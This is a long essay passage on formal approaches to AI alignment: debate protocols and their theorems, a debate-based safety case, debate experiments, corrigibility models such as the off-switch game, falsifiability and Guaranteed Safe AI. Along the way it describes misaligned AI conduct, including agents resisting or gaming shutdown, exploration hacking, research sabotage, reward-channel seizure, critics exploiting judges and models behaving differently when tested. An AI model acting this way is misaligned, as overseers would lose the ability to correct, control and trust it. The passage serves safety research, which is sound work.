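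If Alice's opponent guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the interval containing the flaw, and Alice then divides that interval into ten more. For a 2,048-bit N, he would have to guess right about 308 times in a row. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and doesn't need to. The difficulty of factoring, which protects messages in RSA, also keeps her opponent from exposing the lie.

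This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up unplanned in debates between people. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in 2025 that, because of this problem, theory predicts debate training will not produce approximately honest systems.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the problem by requiring Alice to set out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob then points to one of those steps. Alice can no longer just say that an interval contains no factors. She would have to write out every division, about 10^308 of them, or give a short proof that N is prime, which does not exist.

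If the full argument has T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T steps of computation, even against an opponent who can do vastly more. The human judge answers a constant number of questions, however large T is. So if a conclusion depends on a million small judgments, Alice writes them all down, Bob checks them all, and the human judge looks at a few.

A second theorem covers people who don't always give the same answer to the same question. It requires that a small change in the probabilities of their answers change the probability of the conclusion by at most K times as much. The number of human judgments then grows with K². A debater with a true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time, while one with a false claim wins at most 2/5 of the time against a good opponent. That gap is enough because a majority vote over 101 separate debates would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

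The drawback is that the argument is long. A programming system trained this way would have to explain why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. In the original debate, it would have to defend only the piece that Bob challenged.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues went back to short debates but gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that his probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and human judgment settles the bet in the last round.

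In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some interval, she gains 0.1 when that interval has no factor and loses 0.9 when it does. She can't tell which interval has the factor, so her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

But Bob could say the same thing about a true argument. If N really is prime, all ten claims are true, and his 90% is only slightly off for each of them, yet he has declared the conclusion certainly false. His answers are the same in both cases, so the rules reject both arguments. A true argument succeeds only if it is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε.

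For the ten intervals, ρ is 10, because changing any one of them changes the conclusion. Suppose instead that six of nine studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it requires at least two of the six to be wrong, so ρ is only 3. To deny this conclusion, Bob has to be off by a third on average across the six favourable studies, which gives Alice a much better bet.

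The main theorem bounds Alice's average payoff in a debate with d levels of subclaims. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can get

at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

on nearly every question, against any estimator. Whatever she does, there is also an estimator that holds her average over all questions to

at most Pr[her answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as we like if Bob may compute enough. If η is small, she therefore earns most by answering correctly. The first bound corresponds to completeness and the second to soundness. Only completeness needs stability, so an unstable argument can make the method useless for a question but doesn't help a liar.

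These guarantees can require a lot of computation from Bob. In the drug example with d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/81, or about 0.012. An Alice who is wrong on a fifth of all questions earns at most about 0.010 plus η, so η has to be around 0.001 to make the difference clear. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η² and, for q subclaims per round, with 2^(3q). With nine studies, the product of these two factors alone is more than 10^14. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant, and Bob may need much less computation than this upper bound. Still, arguments become stable by drawing on many pieces of evidence, and each additional piece multiplies the bound by eight. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, includes the question of whether any of the factors can be removed.

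The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. The theorem's first version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### A safety case built on debate

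Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. To show that it won't sabotage the research, they would have to defend four claims:

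1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. The fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors can't cause a disaster.

Theorems support parts of the first two claims. The first is that debaters with realistic computing power can play well enough. The second is that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process in which people judge every possible line of argument. Nobody could run that process, so it serves as a standard of comparison, like the adversary who never sees the ciphertext in the definition of semantic security.

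Whether training produces such debaters is a separate question. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain good arguments so that training never reinforces them. A developer could look for this by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's rewards fall sharply, the two had probably not been debating as well as they could. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking. The third claim also depends on training, since the developers would keep running debates on the agent's answers and retraining it throughout its use.

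The exhaustive process gives true answers only if people judge the individual steps well. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but a debater trained to win will find and use mistakes that people make consistently. Developers could measure these consistent mistakes in mathematics, where they know the right answers, though people may make different mistakes elsewhere. An AI simulation of human judges would also do most of the judging, which adds another possible source of error. Even careful judges could miss a debater who changes a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, because in prover–estimator debate they see only the last step.

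For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, since a capable agent might choose where to make its mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions in a run and one in 1,000 is bad. The developers should expect about five bad actions, and have to show that sabotage would take many more. This argument fails if the agent can coordinate across several runs, or if a single action could be disastrous.

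Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers use safety cases in general. Researchers have mostly used them to justify systems that already exist, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Experiments with trained debaters

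In the 2018 paper, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% for a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels. Later experiments with written arguments mostly found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and gave mixed results otherwise. The newest experiments still use simpler games than prover–estimator debate, so they test the assumptions about training and judges but not the theorem's own conditions.

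Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding a critic stops a model from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also wrote a critique, and its reward for the critique was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. Neither reward used the true answers.

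Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

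The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. The safety case's second claim requires good play to be honest play, which it would not have been without the word limit.

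Bob is also supposed to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined this with five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score, an average of how well it identifies right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the debate made no difference. The judges in those pairs also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the theory, in which a judge gains nothing from an opponent who can't find the flaw.

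Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the assumption about human judgment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

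People therefore learned something from the debates, but they were wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The debaters had not been trained to win, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would resist debaters who had been.

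Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy, which matters for a safety case that relies on simulated human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve their accuracy as a group.

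## Corrigibility: defining an AI system that accepts correction

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and doesn't manipulate them to prevent this. Corrigibility matters when the system's developers have got something wrong. It might be easier to define than alignment, because the definition doesn't have to list everything the system should value.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it once someone switches it off, so by default it has a reason to resist. The programmers have a utility function U_N, which scores outcomes of the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent

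1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent a press,
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it,
4. builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise maximizes U_N.

### Utility indifference

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If the task is worth 100 to the agent and a shutdown only 10, the agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button. If a shutdown is worth 1,000, it may do something alarming to get people to press it.

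Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed making the two cases equally attractive. Under utility indifference, an agent that has taken action a receives U_S plus a correction after a press:

f(a) = E[U_N without a press] − E[U_S after a press]

The agent then expects the same utility either way and won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. But it also won't pay anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the button costs 1 unit of task utility:

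| Software | Without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes software that ignores the button, however harshly U_S punishes this, because the correction refunds the punishment. This fails the fourth requirement.

The agent can also exploit the correction. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent could build a small arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the task is worth 10, so the correction makes a press worth 10 too:

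| Action | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Building the arm violates the third requirement. If someone had already installed an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it, which violates the second requirement. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical presses might solve the coin problem. They expected the machine problem to be harder because compensating the agent is central to the method.

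### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot tries to maximize a human's utility but isn't sure what she wants. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the robot believes.

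The result can fail if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3, so the robot acts without asking. In this example it waits only if it thinks she errs at most 30% of the time, which is its own chance of being wrong about the action. A robot that is 99% sure waits only if it thinks she errs at most 1% of the time, and one that is certain defers only to a human who never errs. People sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken also doesn't defer, even though people most need the off switch in that case.

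*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it isn't much use.

According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI may serve even a perfectly rational human better by not always deferring to her if the two know different things. Suppose an assistant wants to install an update. Only the assistant knows whether the tests have finished, and only the user knows whether her computer is old. The update is worth 10, except on an old computer with the tests unfinished, where it is worth −20. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the assistant can't tell her about the tests. If it always asks, a user with an old computer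 refuses because the update is worth −5 on average, even though it would sometimes have been safe. The assistant serves her better by installing without asking whenever the tests have finished.

### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

In the off-switch game, the robot defers only when it expects deferring to pay. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference an objective of its own. His agent has five utility functions:

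- U₁, deference, is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
- U₂, switch access, is 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as usable as before, and negative otherwise.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, is a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well people or machines could achieve a range of other goals, which is a sign that an action is hard to undo.
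- U₅, usefulness, is the task reward, between −B and B.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. Each weight is smaller than the one before, and they must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest penalty U₄ can give other than zero. If B = 1 and c = 1/2, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 work. An agent that acts without asking then gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if it tells the truth, has no side effects and does the task perfectly. An agent that waits gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if everything else goes wrong. Waiting therefore wins by a margin of at least 1. Similar comparisons give a margin of 5 for telling the truth and 0.5 for avoiding side effects.

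Nayebi's theorem for one round of the game follows from these margins. An optimal agent always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no penalty for side effects, and it pursues the task only within those limits. Unlike the earlier results, the theorem doesn't depend on what the human knows or how well she decides. It is nearly true by construction, since an agent that gets most of its reward for asking will ask. The part about side effects also assumes that the agent always has an option with no penalty. If every useful action measurably affects one of the other goals, there might be no such option.

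Corrigible agents can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, every action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. To guarantee that the agent benefits the human, Nayebi has to assume that she is vigilant and switches it off whenever that looks better given the information she has.

### What happens when the objectives are learned

Developers would have to train a system to estimate these utilities, and it would make mistakes. Let ε_model be the largest error in the estimated weighted sum, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in one round is at most

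(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are the three margins. In the example the second factor is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16%. Multiplying all the weights by ten widens the margins, but it also magnifies any error in the individual estimates by ten.

Over several rounds the guarantee becomes much weaker. Suppose the agent values a reward one round later at only γ times its full value. For T rounds, the bound includes the factor

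1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

because a violation in a late round costs the agent very little in discounted reward, so even a nearly optimal agent might commit one.

The proof also requires each margin to exceed 2γS/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B. Otherwise the agent could gain more in future rewards than it loses by breaking a rule now. Nayebi says suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the best case. But raising one weight to widen its margin also raises S, and with it the bound that all three margins must exceed. The best weights are close to 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a tiny task weight. The margins are then about 1 and S is about 5, so γ has to be below 1/11. At γ = 1/11, the factor for ten rounds is about 2.6 billion. Reinforcement-learning agents that plan ahead usually have a γ close to 1. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards,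 but he doesn't prove the theorem with clipping.

His guarantee of benefit over several rounds is weaker still. It requires the worst expected task reward in any round to be at least B. Since no reward exceeds B, every round must achieve the maximum, so the formula allows no error.

### Modified agents and the bounded test

These theorems assume that the agent still has its original objectives. If an attacker may have replaced them, someone has to check whether the agent still accepts correction, and Nayebi proves that no program can do this for every possible agent.

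An agent could go through the even numbers above 2 and disable its off switch if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether this agent will ever misbehave would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. An attacker could replace the search with any other program and have the agent misbehave when that program stops. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi extends the argument to checkers that use debate or other methods of oversight. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, so designers can avoid the problem by building agents they know how to analyse.

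Nayebi also claims that an efficient test exists if the tester checks only a limited number of steps. The tester runs the agent many times, adds noise to the results for differential privacy, and declares the agent safe if the measured rate of violations is below 1/4. But Nayebi defines "safe" as having zero probability of a violation within those steps, so an agent that commits a violation in a tenth of its runs is unsafe by this definition and would still usually pass.

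A better sampling test wouldn't prove that an agent is safe. Suppose an agent guesses a random solution to a puzzle and misbehaves only if the guess is right. It is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient test for safety could therefore determine whether any given puzzle with easily checked solutions has one, which complexity theorists believe no efficient method can do. Sampling can show only that violations are rare. After 3,000 clean runs, for example, a tester can be about 95% confident that the agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000.

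### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi favours corrigibility partly because it involves few objectives. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of communication. A group of N agents, both people and AI systems, considers M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, on each objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, except with some small probability δ. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs a number of bits on the order of at least

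M · N² · log(1/ε)

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Twice as many objectives need twice as many bits, and twice as many agents need four times as many. For a class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound rises to

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. D can be enormous, since 40 yes/no facts already describe about a trillion states.

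Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The first formula supports this only if M is extremely large, because a thousand objectives need just 200 times as many bits as five. Both formulas describe the worst case, and agreeing on the values people actually hold could be easier. AI systems may also get much of the necessary information from their training text.

### A cryptographer's questions

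Neither the off-switch game nor Nayebi's main theorems include an adversary. In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is to achieve what the human wants. In Nayebi's game, the human may behave in any way, but the agent faithfully maximizes the objective its designers specified, and nobody can forge the human's approval. The model therefore doesn't cover a prompt injection that says "the operator has approved this". *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) earlier proved that a safety layer makes agents corrigible in many "non-hostile universes", but it also left open what happens after a successful attack.

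A challenger could check some of what determines who wins Nayebi's game. It can tell from a log whether the agent waited. To identify a lie, it has to know the true state of the world, which it does in a simulation but often not in real use. To calculate U₄, it has to compare the agent's beliefs after acting with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing, and a trained network doesn't store its beliefs in a form the challenger can read directly. These questions are still narrower than the one Villa and colleagues' challenger has to decide, which is whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless.

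The objectives could also have loopholes. Soares and colleagues argued against adding penalties for deception to an agent's goals, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. U₃, for example, allows statements that are true but misleading. The 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replies that U₄ blocks such statements when they lead to irreversible outcomes. That works only if the goals in U₄ include whatever the misled person stands to lose.

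Another objection is that Nayebi's weighted sum is itself a single reward, and he proves that no single reward can guarantee all five requirements if, among other things, the agent can rewrite its reward. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights make safety outweigh the task. This is true in his game, but the game has no action for rewriting rewards. If it had one, the impossibility proof would seem to apply to the weighted sum as well.

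To apply the theorems to a trained network, developers have to know that both errors are small. The theorems require one of them to be bounded on every possible history, whereas the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which developers can estimate by testing. A model with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong on a rare input, as the work on backdoors shows. The other error, ε_ctrl, depends on how the network behaves in use. A model that cooperates in tests but not afterwards has a large ε_ctrl that testing may not reveal. The 2025 version called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to estimate each utility in current language models. The 2026 version drops that word from its abstract and says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

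## The arguments over carrying the method to alignment

Nayebi's theorems describe an idealized agent exactly, but nobody knows how to check whether a trained network meets their conditions. Some researchers expect better definitions and tools to close this gap, as they did for encryption after 1982. Others think AI systems differ from ciphers in ways that no definition can overcome.

### Definitions without proofs

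Rogaway makes the most modest case for the method, which is that definitions are useful even if nobody proves anything about them. He blames a good deal of unproductive argument in cryptography on people discussing goals they haven't defined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, similarly argues that if an AI proposal exists only in words, its inventor can answer any objection by saying he meant something else.

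Yudkowsky uses AIXI as his example of a proposal precise enough to be plainly wrong. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. It maximizes the numbers it receives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that its builders would control these numbers and use them to train it. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI would get higher numbers by seizing the channel and keeping everyone else away from it, and anyone who read the formula could see that Hay was right.

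Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, thought that an AI would do science and create art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it observes. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could achieve this goal much better by building machines that encrypt long streams of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted zeros look random, so the AI can't compress them at first. Once it has the key, it can compress a billion bits into a one-line description.

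Rogaway also gives reasons for caution. A precise definition can capture a goal that hardly matters. He and Bellare once defined entity authentication, in which Alice learns that Bob was present a moment ago. He came to think that goal was nearly pointless, because Bob may have left by the time she knows. In 2004 he wrote that cryptography was in a "crisis of complexity". For its most complicated goals, which are still simpler than alignment, what people called definitions and proofs no longer seemed rigorous or convincing to him.

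The UK's AISI is funding research to find out how much theory can contribute. AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It divides these questions among disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The agenda includes problem lists on cryptography and complexity theory. Critics of theory can accept such an agenda because it doesn't depend on the theoretical work succeeding.

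### Naor's test

In 2003 Moni Naor proposed ranking cryptographic assumptions by how easily somebody could show that they are false. To test the assumption that factoring is hard, a challenger can multiply two large random primes and publish the product. Anyone with a fast factoring method can send back the primes, and the challenger multiplies them to check. Cryptographers now usually call an assumption falsifiable if an efficient challenger can run a game that some efficient adversary wins exactly when the assumption is false.

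The test matters because years of failed attacks are evidence for an assumption only if everyone would recognize a success.

The claim "this model is aligned" does badly on the test. Suppose a critic claims to have found a situation in which the model works against its developers' intentions. The challenger has to recreate the situation, run the model and judge the result, but no program can decide in general whether a result is good. Some situations are also impossible to recreate. If the model would misbehave only once it controlled a power grid, the challenger would have to give it control of a real one, because a simulation would not be an adequate substitute if the model could tell the difference.

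Rare failures add to the challenger's work. Naor distinguished challenges by whether the challenger's work grows with 1/ε or only with its logarithm, where ε is the adversary's small probability of success. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a billion, a challenger who samples conversations needs about a billion of them to see one failure. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30.

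Cryptographers sometimes use assumptions that fail the test. One concerns a secret number a. Anyone who receives g and g^a can choose a number c and compute the pair g^c and (g^a)^c. The assumption is that nobody can produce such a pair without knowing c. To refute it, someone would have to present an algorithm that produces such pairs and show that nobody could extract c from its workings, and no known challenge establishes that. The assumption is about what an algorithm knows, much as "aligned" is a claim about what a system is trying to do. Cryptographers are more suspicious of such assumptions than of those that pass the test, but they have built useful proof systems on them.

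Narrower claims about AI can be falsifiable. For example, a critic can test the claim "This model never switches off its activity log in this simulated office" by submitting a prompt and having a program check the log. Developers could make thousands of claims like this, and years of failed attacks would be real evidence that the claims hold. But developers would still need an argument that a model which satisfies all of them is aligned.

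### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a much more ambitious proposal. David Dalrymple's 16 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
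- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In cryptographic terms, the specification is a winning condition, and the world model serves as a threat model. The world model lets a verifier check whether an action is likely to hurt someone, rather than only which outputs follow from which inputs.

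Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports theory in general more than proofs in particular, and a bridge doesn't have to withstand an intelligent opponent.

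Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that guarantees of this kind apply to simplified models and not to the world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules, and a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that covered the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer.

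Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson and other critics. She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but says the model doesn't have to be exact. It can overestimate the range of what might happen, as long as the truth always falls within that range.

Suppose an AI controls a chemical tank that must stay below 100 degrees. The world model assumes only that the temperature never rises by more than 5 degrees a minute. A simple backup controller can stop any rise within two minutes, during which the tank could warm by up to 10 degrees. The tank is therefore recoverable at 90 degrees or below. Each minute, a checker lets the AI continue if the tank will certainly still be recoverable a minute later, and otherwise hands control to the backup. At 85 degrees the AI may continue, and at 86 the backup takes over. This method doesn't require anyone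 to understand the AI or predict the exact temperature.

But suppose a fault lets the tank warm by 8 degrees a minute. The checker allows the AI to continue at 85 degrees, and a minute later the tank is at 93. The backup takes over, but the temperature may rise another 16 degrees to 109. Although the proof was correct, it relied on a wrong model, as happened with SSH.

Ammann recommends monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations don't match the model. A comment quoted under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That objection is unfair, because the monitor tests the model that the guarantee depends on. But in the tank example, the first mismatched observation arrives too late.

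Overestimating also rules out useful things. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe. Ammann suggests in reply that modellers could show a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. Allowing only viruses that pass this check would also block some helpful gene therapies.

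Ammann also considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and says it isn't a solution to alignment in the full sense. She says it suits subjects with well-understood science, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a portfolio of methods, but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that many papers substantially over-claim. Given Ammann's concessions, she and the critics disagree mainly about how many important problems the approach can address.

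### What happened to ARIA's programme

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan was to show that AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

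The plan has changed considerably. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain the needed abilities soon. He became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and she thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

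ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In 2026 it invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them, which resembles how cryptographers work.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a mathematical failure. Still, the programme has moved from proving properties of AI's behaviour in the world to proving properties of software that AI writes, where specifications are much easier to state. It runs until the end of 2027, so it may finish without testing the original claim on a large scale.

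Dalrymple himself has become more optimistic about alignment for reasons that have little to do with proofs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. By July his estimate of doom was below 5%. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says his long conversations with recent models suggest they are becoming wise. He calls this evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He may be right, but other people can't check this claim, and Naor's test is meant to identify claims they can check.

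### Whose values go into the specification?

People disagree about what AI systems should do, as they do about privacy, and they change their minds. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange, Dalrymple and Gabriel Alfour debated whether anyone has yet discovered a natural concept of what it means to be good. Alfour disagreed sharply with Dalrymple's current view that the most efficient way for an AI to become capable involves learning human concepts and making them more coherent, which would make alignment much easier.

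Asking people to vote doesn't always produce a specification. Suppose three equally large groups rank three rules for how a medical assistant should deliver bad news:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always tell the patient | Tell only if asked | Ask the family first |
| 2 | Tell only if asked | Ask the family first | Always tell the patient |
| 3 | Ask the family first | Always tell the patient | Tell only if asked |

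Two of the three groups prefer "always tell" to "tell only if asked", two prefer "tell only if asked" to "ask the family", and two prefer "ask the family" to "always tell". A majority would therefore prefer a different rule whichever one the designers choose.

Dalrymple and colleagues want public deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable, and they allow for several specifications at once. Ammann's programme also funds research on how groups with different preferences could bargain over a specification. The best reply to the objection is that a safety specification can cover much less than human values. The three groups could all agree that the assistant must not give a fatal dose. An explicit rule also gives people something specific to argue about, as the census dispute over differential privacy showed. But a proof establishes less about alignment as the specification leaves more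 out.

### Nobody designs a model's weights

A cryptographer can choose a scheme's structure so that a reduction will work, but nobody chooses a model's parameters to make a proof possible. Training adjusts billions of them until the model performs well. The specification of AES takes a few dozen pages, but the alignment researcher Jan Leike has argued that any theorem about a model with 175 billion parameters would be at least 175 gigabytes long, because it has to state the parameters.

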